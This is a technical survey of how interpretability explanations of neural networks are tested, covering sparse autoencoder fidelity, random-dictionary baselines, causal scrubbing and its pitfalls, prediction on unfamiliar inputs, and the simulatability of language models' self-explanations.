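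Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the labels reflect people's definition of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE could represent the model's concept accurately and still do worse on people's labels. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would be a fairer test of an explanation, because the model's behaviour would determine the correct answer.

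In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso considers the loss of interest in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) an overcorrection, although he says they did not help his own research. He grants that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance. But researchers can keep the error as a separate node in a circuit, and if that node does not matter for a behaviour, the SAE has captured what matters for that behaviour. He also blames some of the poor results on the automatic labelling of features, which should improve as language models get better at writing precise descriptions. He suggests improving SAEs by using earlier tokens to help choose the active features, and by trying models of concepts other than sums of directions.

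Checking the error node shows only whether the omission matters for the prompts tested. In the DeepMind experiment, the loss was barely detectable until the prompts changed, so a small error node on familiar prompts would be weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

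## Can an explanation match the outputs and still be wrong about the mechanism?

As Rudin's COMPAS example illustrates, an explanation can match the target model's outputs without following the same steps. The two may then give different outputs on untested inputs. For example, suppose one program returns its input unchanged and another removes any minus sign. Their outputs are identical for positive numbers but differ for −1. Fidelity on the tested inputs therefore doesn't establish fidelity elsewhere, unless the explanation and the model also work in the same way.

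Two programs can produce the same output for every possible input and still work differently. Quicksort and mergesort both sort any list, but quicksort divides the list around a chosen value, while mergesort merges shorter sorted lists. The difference matters to someone who wants to change one part of the program and predict the result, though not to someone who only wants sorted lists.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the mechanism to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer match the model's on data from a stated distribution. This is stricter than fidelity because the explanation has to match the model at every layer. But the result still depends on the chosen data, and matching activations don't establish how the model computes each layer from the previous one. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two groups that each published an apparently valid explanation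 of how the same model performs an algorithmic task, but the two mechanisms were incompatible.

### A transcoder that memorises

A transcoder can match a layer's output and still compute it differently, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows with a network simple enough to check by hand. The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

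$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A faithful transcoder should have the same two features for each number. Olah trained one on lists in which each entry was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly these features.

He then made 5% of the training examples identical, using the list $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

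$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. This feature responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. The ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$. The output is still right, because the absolute value of 1 is 1, but the target model has no neuron for this particular list. The transcoder memorised an input that the target model treats like any other.

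The sparsity penalty favours memorising $p$ because this takes one active feature, while the target model's own method takes three. In Olah's tests, whether such memorising features appeared depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

The two methods give different results near $p$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so the memorising feature has strength $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.7, the target model lowers only its first output. The memorising feature also falls to 0.7, and if no other feature is active, all three outputs fall with it. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that each output depends on all three inputs.

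The *Jacobian* of a layer records this kind of dependence. It is a table showing how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers, the two Jacobians at $p$ would be

$$J_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To fix this, Olah penalises the difference between the two tables during training. Computing the full tables would take a huge amount of computation, so he multiplies both by a random vector $v$ and penalises $\|J_{\text{target}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|_2^2$, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off.

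Olah asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, and he tried the remedy only on toy problems. A transcoder can partly evade the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the Jacobian exactly may also not be desirable in a language model. If the model stores several properties in the same neurons, some entries in its Jacobian reflect interference between them, which an explanation need not copy. Language models also memorise some texts, so a memorising feature in a transcoder can be faithful to the model. Its presence doesn't show whether the target model memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

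This transcoder would also pass Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test on its training data, because the network has only one layer and the transcoder reproduces that layer's output correctly.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

A dictionary can get almost all of its features wrong and still reconstruct activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations of 100 numbers each. They drew 3,200 random directions to serve as the true features and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each a dictionary of the correct size, 3,200 features, and a target of 20 active at a time. The four types were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest entries across a batch of activations) and Matryoshka (which arranges its features in a hierarchy).

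When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's result to its strict limit on each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

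Such alternatives exist because 3,200 directions are a lot for a 100-dimensional space. For any given vector, the closest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so subtracting the right multiple of it removes about 12% of the squared length. Doing this 20 times, each time on what remains, leaves about 8%. With enough steps, a search could therefore explain about 90% of the variance using a dictionary unrelated to the true features.

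In the second version of the test, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. These percentages understate how much of a typical activation the SAEs got right, because the most common 8% of features in this test account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. Still, the variance explained does not show that the rare features are missing.

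Features in this test occur independently, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, all four explained at least 77% of the variance. The average similarity between a true feature and its nearest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three.

### Dictionaries with random parts

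Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues needed another way to check dictionaries trained on real activations. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines whose ability to learn they had restricted:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns when to use them. The best version draws these directions from a distribution with the same overall pattern of variation as real activations, so they are not entirely uninformed.
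- The *frozen encoder* keeps random encoder weights, which largely fix what each feature responds to. Only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts from random directions and lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

If the usual tests detect features that an SAE has learned from the model, ordinary SAEs should score well above these baselines. The interpretability test resembles Cunningham and colleagues' method, except that the language model judges only which of 100 texts activate a feature, not how strongly. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and the baselines 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

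*Probing* measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, such as whether a review is favourable. *Causal editing* measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people in Paris speak. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

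| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise the results as 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, using the best baseline for each test. No single baseline does that well on both. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but falls far behind on editing.

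The editing scores should be compared with 0.5, which is what an edit that does nothing would score. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, and for such an edit these are 0 and 1. Measured from 0.5, the frozen decoder keeps only about a quarter of the ordinary SAE's advantage. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, even ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and one baseline on Llama that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. A near-tie in these cases shows only that hardly any edits worked.

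The soft-frozen decoder does match the ordinary SAE on editing, but it can learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $d_0$ is the starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, the feature can become

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u.$$

Training can set $u$ freely, so the feature can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any concept's direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any feature can exactly match a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$. That rules out an exact match but not a similarity of 0.6, and training can still change the encoder without restriction.

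Korznikov and colleagues also tried tighter limits on how far the directions could move. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a feature can have a component of at most 0.31 along a new direction. Probing then scored 0.64 and editing 0.68, compared with editing scores of 0.55 to 0.56 when the directions could not move. Small movements therefore seem to account for most of the success at editing. The directions in ordinary SAEs may also move less than expected. After 5% of its training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still near their starting points. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that much of what SAEs achieve comes from small adjustments to random directions, but do not claim to have confirmed this.

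Across all the models and layers, ordinary SAEs did significantly better than a baseline in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Training therefore finds something that random directions lack. But a probing score of 0.69, or an interpretability score of 0.87, is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, because a largely random dictionary can score the same. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

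Korznikov and colleagues tested whether features may be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not, by probing with the best five features instead of one. The ordinary SAE scored 0.85 and the best baseline 0.80. This gap is wider than with one feature, but they consider it too small to show that groups are meaningful. They describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE train the three baselines alongside it.

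### Random networks and repeated runs

Researchers can also randomise the target model instead of the dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (Heap et al., 2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs produce features even for transformers with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the text, because different words enter it as different vectors and the random layers keep many of them distinct. A feature that responds to the names of months can therefore describe the text without describing anything the network has learned. Interpretable features in a trained model are evidence about its mechanism only to the extent that they go beyond what a random network would produce.

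Another check is whether a second training run produces the same features. Delisle and Tan applied this check to the features with the largest effect. Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* (2025) that two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of all their features. Massive activations explain part of this instability in some models.

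The other 70% may still be real features. The model may have more features than the dictionary can hold, and each run may learn a different selection. If each run learned a random sample of the true features, an overlap of 30% would imply that the model has about 3.3 times as many features as the dictionary can hold. But the runs may instead have divided the same activations in incompatible ways, as the SAEs on artificial data did. We can't tell which from the overlap alone. In either case, a feature's absence from one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it.

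### Testing a mechanism by swapping activations

A more direct test of an explanation is to change the network in ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this into a procedure. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram and states which part of the network corresponds to each box. If two inputs give a box the same value, the explanation implies that the corresponding activations are interchangeable. The procedure swaps such activations at random and measures how well the network still performs.

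Redwood Research illustrate this with a small circuit that takes three numbers. Under the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D answers "yes" if either check succeeds. A further part, C, also feeds into D but is supposed to be irrelevant. Take the input (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "yes". One round of scrubbing might go as follows:

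1. For D, choose another input with the answer "yes", such as (1, 9, 2).
2. For A, note that the first number in (1, 9, 2) is not greater than 3, and choose another input of which this is true, such as (2, 8, 5). Keep only its first number and take the other two from a random input, so that A runs on, say, (2, 0, 4).
3. For B, note that 9 is greater than 3 and choose another input whose second number is too. B might run on (9, 7, 8), where only the 7 matters.
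4. Run C on an unrelated random input.
5. Let D combine these results.

If the explanation is right, D still answers "yes", even though its inputs come from several different examples. Suppose that A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 5. For the input (8, 0, 4), the explanation allows a 4 to replace the 8. A's and B's checks then both fail, so the answer changes to "no". Over many rounds, changes like this raise the network's loss, which shows that the explanation is wrong.

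Many researchers test a part of a network by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Redwood Research prefers the activation from another input, because this removes the information about the current input while still giving later layers values they normally receive.

One test of the method used a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The explanation being tested had three parts. The first identified which attention heads (the parallel units within an attention sublayer) carry the answer. The second described how two of those heads check that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and that the sequence starts with an opening one. The third described how another head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The results are scaled so that the normal model scores 100% and a model with shuffled labels scores 0%. The first part combined with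 one of the others recovered 84% or 88% of the performance, depending on which, but all three together recovered only 72%.

They also tested *induction*, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. The simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered 35% of the performance. Adding several more routes for information raised this to 86%.

A higher score doesn't always indicate a better explanation. An explanation in which every detail of the input matters allows no swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. Adding a route to an explanation also reduces what the test can swap, which may account for part of any improvement in the score.

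Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of the method, later wrote that he no longer knew how to interpret scores such as 20% or 50%. He says Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability because of the low scores, and he believes that nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy. Another researcher replied that the explanation of the modular addition network had held up well under the same kind of test.

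### How a false explanation can pass

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small programs whose workings they knew. One program adds four digits by computing $x_0 + x_1$, then adding $x_2$, then $x_3$. They scrubbed it under 24 explanations, one for each possible order. The correct order gave an error of zero, as did swapping the first two digits, which leaves every intermediate sum unchanged. The error grew with the number of steps that an explanation got wrong. Causal scrubbing can therefore distinguish between procedures with identical outputs if the explanation spells out the intermediate steps, but all 24 orders pass if the explanation has a single box labelled "adds the digits".

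A more serious failure is that an explanation can pass the test even when it gives the wrong outputs. The original version of the method compares average performance before and after the swaps, so gains on some inputs can cancel losses on others. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as favourable whenever they contain the word "great". The test set has 200 favourable reviews, of which 150 contain the word, and 200 unfavourable ones, of which 50 do. The classifier labels 300 of the 400 reviews correctly.

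A false explanation is that the classifier recognises whether a review is favourable. Under this explanation, any favourable review can replace any other, and likewise for unfavourable ones. Three quarters of the favourable reviews contain "great" and three quarters of the unfavourable ones don't, so after a random swap the classifier has a 75% chance of being right about any review.

| Reviews | Number | Right before swapping | Right after swapping, on average |
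|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier was right | 300 | 300 | 225 |
| Classifier was wrong | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| All | 400 | 300 | 300 |

The explanation recovers 100% of the performance, although it wrongly predicts the classifier's answer for a quarter of the reviews. The explanation "it recognises the right answer" passes this test for any classifier, because swapping reviews that have the same right answer doesn't change the share of correct answers. Scheurer and colleagues found that errors cancel out in this way mainly when the target model makes many mistakes.

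The effects of leaving out two parts of a network can also cancel out. Redwood Research describe networks in which one part applies a rule of thumb and another part suppresses it. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing part only worsens performance, so an explanation that leaves it out makes the scrubbed network look better than it should. This gain can hide the loss from leaving out a useful part.

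Comparing the results input by input would expose the false explanation of the review classifier, because the classifier's answer changes on 150 of the 400 reviews. The argument for comparing averages is that a network's outputs contain random interference, which an explanation of why the network performs well shouldn't have to reproduce. Another option is to look for the most damaging swap the explanation allows. In the example, replacing every favourable review with one that lacks "great" and every unfavourable review with one that contains it would make the classifier get all 400 wrong. But a worst case gives less information about how wrong an explanation is.

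Causal scrubbing makes only the swaps that should leave the output unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a related theory of when an algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. As a participant in the discussion of causal scrubbing pointed out, tests in that tradition can also include swaps that should change the output, to check that it changes as predicted. If someone replaces a favourable review with an unfavourable one, the false explanation implies that the classifier will always answer "unfavourable", but it does so only 75% of the time.

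Even with these improvements, the tests can use only the available data. If every favourable review in the test set contained "great" and no unfavourable one did, no swap between reviews could distinguish between the two accounts of the classifier. Shlegeris came to favour judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs on which the model fails.

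## Does the explanation predict what the model does on new inputs?

A new review can distinguish between the two explanations of the film-review classifier even when no swap between the available reviews can. If the classifier detects the word "great", it should label "a great waste of an evening" as favourable, whereas if it detects whether the writer liked the film, it should label the review as unfavourable. Whichever label it gives, one explanation's prediction will be wrong.

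Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that interpretability researchers usually test explanations by predicting the effects of changing a model's internal activations, and rarely by predicting what the model does on new inputs.

### What a fair test needs

Researchers have to fix the explanation before they see the model's answers to the new inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* separates an explanation's accuracy, which is how probable it makes the data it was fitted to, from its *fruitfulness*, which is how probable it makes data nobody had when the explanation was made. Adding exceptions for known cases improves accuracy but may not improve fruitfulness. An explanation in English is also vague enough that someone who already knows the answers can often find a reading that fits them. Researchers should therefore write down the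 explanation's predictions before seeing the answers, along with the kinds of input for which it makes none.

The test also needs a baseline that ignores the explanation. Suppose a chat model refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a test set. Someone who always predicts a refusal is right 95% of the time, so an explanation that raises their accuracy to 96% adds one percentage point. This gain over the baseline is called the *uplift*. A fair baseline uses any other information that is easy to get, such as the model's earlier answers or its confidence in them.

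Some of the test inputs should differ in kind from those used to build the explanation. What the explanation misses may not show up on familiar inputs, as happened in the DeepMind experiment on harmful requests. The most informative inputs are those for which rival explanations predict different answers.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, and find that none meets all three standards. They give SAEs and probes a "maybe" for predictiveness.

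### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An early test of this kind replaced part of a network with a simpler version and checked whether the two still agreed on unfamiliar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can draw on, and it draws most on the tokens whose keys best match the query. They tried three simplifications:

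- keeping only the few directions along which the queries and keys vary most
- sorting the queries and keys into clusters and replacing each one with the centre of its cluster
- making the head attend only to the token with the best match.

They chose the directions and clusters using 1,000 training sequences. The third simplification doesn't depend on any data.

The first task was to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The network had two layers with one head each, and its vectors had 32 dimensions. Friedman and colleagues simplified the head in the second layer, which finds the opening bracket that still needs closing. When they kept four dimensions, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the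 original was almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. On strings nested more than 10 deep, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

Anyone who relied on these simplified networks would have underestimated the original. The strongest directions in the queries and keys encode whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and the simplified head tends to confuse depths two levels apart, which the original seems to distinguish using weaker directions. Activations on the training strings may hardly vary along some of the directions needed for greater depths, so a method fitted to those strings would discard those directions.

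Making the head attend only to the best match would instead have led people to overestimate the original. This version closely matched the original except on deeply nested strings, where it was right slightly more often.

An ordinary test on fresh data would have revealed part of the drop in agreement. The strings with familiar patterns were much shorter than typical training strings, with at most 30 brackets. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the same source as the training data, almost all had new patterns, and the results were nearly the same as on long strings with new patterns. The drop on deeper nesting would have appeared only with strings from a different source.

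The second task was to predict the next character in computer code, using networks trained on Java with four layers of four heads each. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and measured how often the network's predictions still agreed with the original's, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest drop came from simplifying a head that appears to perform induction, which means copying earlier text. On words that had already appeared in the code, agreement was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for an unfamiliar language.

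Agreement was no lower on unfamiliar, more deeply nested Java than on ordinary Java, perhaps because the surrounding code helps show which bracket comes next. In another task, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. The simplified versions did as well as before on new combinations containing a verb that had appeared only on its own in training, but slightly worse on longer sequences.

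The experiments used small networks and simplified one attention head at a time. They show that a simplified model can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still frequently disagree with it on others, but they don't show how often this happens in large language models.

### Forecasting which rule a network has learned

Li and colleagues asked whether a network's internals on familiar inputs could reveal how it would treat unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings with one type of bracket. Two rules fit all the training data:

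- *Equal count*: answer "true" if the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- *Nesting*: answer "true" if, in addition, no bracket closes before it opens.

The string "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but its third bracket closes nothing, so only the equal-count rule gives "true". The training data contained no such strings. All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but on 1,000 strings like this one they behaved very differently.

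To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the last position, where the network gives its answer. A position in the string is a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both. They predicted that a network with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

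Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nesting rule's answer on more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the networks that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head. A network can pass this threshold and still break the rule on many strings, and only 28 of the 270 networks followed it on at least 90% of them. The test therefore predicts a network's general tendency, but not its answer to a particular string.

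Li and colleagues also compared the head test with two other predictors. One used simple statistics of the attention patterns, and the other used only three training settings: the network's depth, its number of heads and its weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table shows the probability that each predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above one that does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

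| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks with held-out settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the first column, the baseline that ignores the networks' internals performs best. A third of the networks have one layer, and none of those learned the nesting rule, so the number of layers alone is enough to predict many of the answers.

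In the second column, all the networks in each test group have the same depth and weight decay. The baseline can distinguish them only by their number of heads, which hardly affects the rule they learn, so it was bound to score close to 0.5. The column shows that attention patterns contain information that the training settings can't provide about how networks with nearly identical training will differ, but it doesn't show that the settings are poor predictors in general.

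The second experiment used 79 larger transformers trained to turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network can move the first auxiliary verb to the front ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?") or correctly move the main one ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"). In training, the first auxiliary was always the main one. The networks differed essentially only in their random seeds. Li and colleagues looked in each network for a head that attends to the main auxiliary, and found one in 59 of them. Of those 59, 76% usually moved the main auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences like the example. Of all the networks that usually did so, 85% had such a head.

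These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks, or 67%, usually moved the main auxiliary. Predicting this for every network would have been right 67% of the time, while predicting it only for networks with the head would have been right about 72% of the time. The head is informative, since only about 40% of the networks without it moved the main auxiliary, but it improves accuracy by only about five percentage points.

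An explanation can predict a network's behaviour without describing the mechanism that produces it. Li and colleagues tested whether the heads that predict the nesting rule also cause it by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly, which removed the patterns. Networks whose heads always favoured violations became worse at following the rule on unfamiliar strings. Networks with another type of hierarchical head, which favours violations only if the string's last bracket is a violation, became better at it, so the pattern used to predict the rule had been interfering with it. In the question task, removing the pattern changed the results by less than one percentage point.

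The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were weakly correlated, at 0.24. A circuit that leaves out everything with little effect on familiar inputs may therefore leave out parts that matter on other inputs. In 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, the answer to an unfamiliar string depended only on its first bracket. These networks can't have relied on the first bracket alone for familiar strings, because that would have given the wrong answer on half of those that break both rules. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned this first-bracket rule early in training and still contain it, but suppress it on familiar inputs.

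This method needs many networks trained on the same task and a known set of rules they might have learned. Developers of a large language model usually have neither.

### Forecasting whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a single model, the openly released chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried to predict whether it would answer correctly when they changed irrelevant details of a task, such as the language of the names in it. They reasoned that if the model uses a known mechanism to get familiar cases right, it is more likely to get a new case right if it uses the same mechanism there.

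In the Alice and Bob task, the mechanism includes an internal variable for whether the correct name comes first or second in the sentence. Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses it as follows:

1. On familiar sentences, find the part of the activation that carries this variable. Replacing this part should change the answer from one name to the other.
2. Run the model on a new sentence and record the same part of its activation.
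3. Insert the recorded part into several familiar sentences that the model gets right.
4. Check how often the model now gives the name in the position that the recorded part should indicate. The more often it does, the more likely its answer to the new sentence is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's confidence in its answers and with linear probes that don't use the known mechanism. The table shows five of the ten changes they tested. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one.

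| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices: new currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Alice and Bob: names in another language | 98%, 83% | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts: another language | 90%, 86% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Multiple-choice exam: distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction: longer input | 97%, 96% | 0.93 | 0.86 |

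Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. It helped most on the Alice-and-Bob and price tasks, whose mechanisms researchers know well. It helped only slightly on the exam, which covers subjects from law to algebra and whose questions share only one known mechanism, the selection of an option. On exam questions in the familiar format, the model's confidence was a better predictor than counterfactual simulation.

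This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help on unfamiliar inputs, and the baselines are sensible. But the method has to run the model on the new input first, so it estimates whether the model's answer is likely to be right rather than predicting that answer in advance.

Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role predict a model's behaviour better than other features do, while Li and colleagues could predict behaviour from heads that worked against the rule. These results are compatible because researchers who compare hundreds of networks can observe that a side effect of learning a rule usually accompanies it. When they study one model on changing inputs, a pattern that merely accompanied correct answers on familiar inputs may stop doing so on new ones.

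An explanation can also suggest a failure that nobody has looked for. In a 2026 study of a counting task, cited by Li and colleagues, Gurnee and other researchers inspected a model's attention patterns, predicted a specific way it could fail, and confirmed the prediction by constructing a kind of visual illusion for the model. This is closer to prediction in the ordinary sense, though we can't tell from one success how often such predictions come true.

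### Scoring a written label

Many explanations are in words, so a person or a language model has to derive predictions from them. For labels of neurons and features, the usual test is *simulation scoring*, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for neurons in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues used it for SAE features, scoring labels by the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths.

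A high score can hide a label's failure on most of the tokens that activate the feature. Suppose a feature is strongly active on the names of months and weakly active on other words about dates, such as "Tuesday" and "deadline". Its label is "names of months", and the predictions from that label are as follows for a text of 1,000 tokens:

| Tokens | Number | Actual strength | Predicted strength |
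|---|---|---|---|
| Names of months | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other words about dates | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Everything else | 890 | 0 | 0 |

The average strength is 0.2 in reality and 0.1 in the predictions, and the variances are 1.06 and 0.99. The average product of actual and predicted strength is 1, so the score is

$$\frac{1 - 0.2 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{1.06 \times 0.99}} \approx 0.96.$$

The label gets an almost perfect score even though it misses 100 of the 110 tokens on which the feature is active. A label that correctly predicted the 100 weak activations but missed the 10 strong ones would score only 0.26. Correlation depends on the product of the predicted and actual strengths, so a token with strength 10 affects the score far more than one with strength 1.

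In this example, the weak activations make up half of the feature's total strength, and the later layers receive them too. They might still be noise that the label need not describe. Setting them to zero and measuring the change in the model's output would show whether they matter. Reporting separately what share of the active tokens the label predicts would also help.

The choice of test text also affects the score. A random sample of 100 tokens from this text has about a one-in-three chance of containing no month. Without a month, the label predicts zero for every token, so the correlation is undefined. Adding texts with strong activations avoids this problem but gives the strong activations even more weight.

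Even a perfect simulation score would show only that the label describes when the feature is active. Predicting what the model will do also requires knowing how the feature affects the output.

### Predicting from the model's own explanation

Language models can also explain their own answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these explanations help people predict the model's answers to related questions, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*. For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't.

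In the full test, a language model wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation. People judged which answer, if any, followed from the explanation. They could use common sense where the explanation left something open, but had to accept what it said even if they disagreed. Questions with no inferred answer were dropped. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model being explained gave the answer people inferred. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions, so an explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original question scores low.

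For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on questions with two possible answers. Reasoning written before the answer was not substantially more precise than an explanation written afterwards. Precision was also unrelated to how correct and coherent people found the explanation, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make those explanations more predictive.

To check the test, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect a very bad explanation. The human judges agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. GPT-4 agreed with them about as well, at 0.49.

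Precision is measured only on the questions that an explanation covers. For factual questions, the explanation implied an answer to at most 59% of the related questions. At 80% precision, it would correctly predict the model's answer to about 47% of them, even though the questions had been written to fit the explanation.

Nor does a precision of 80% show that the explanation helped. Someone who knows the subject may predict the model's answers just as well from the original question and answer. Later studies therefore measure uplift directly. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor $P$ sees a question $x$, the model's answer $y$ and a related question $x'$, and predicts the answer to $x'$, first without the explanation $e$ and then with it:

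$$\text{uplift} = \text{accuracy of } P(x, y, e, x') - \text{accuracy of } P(x, y, x')$$

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two stages with both people and language models as predictors.

For open-ended tasks, no explanation can determine the exact output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) therefore allows predictions that only narrow down the possible outputs. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the 2024 Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording.

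*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) reports a stricter test, based on unusual behaviour and mistakes by two Qwen models with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. Five language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, tried to predict how changes to the prompt would affect each Qwen model's output. They saw either the transcript alone or the transcript with the Qwen model's own explanation. The explanations did not improve the predictions for either Qwen model.

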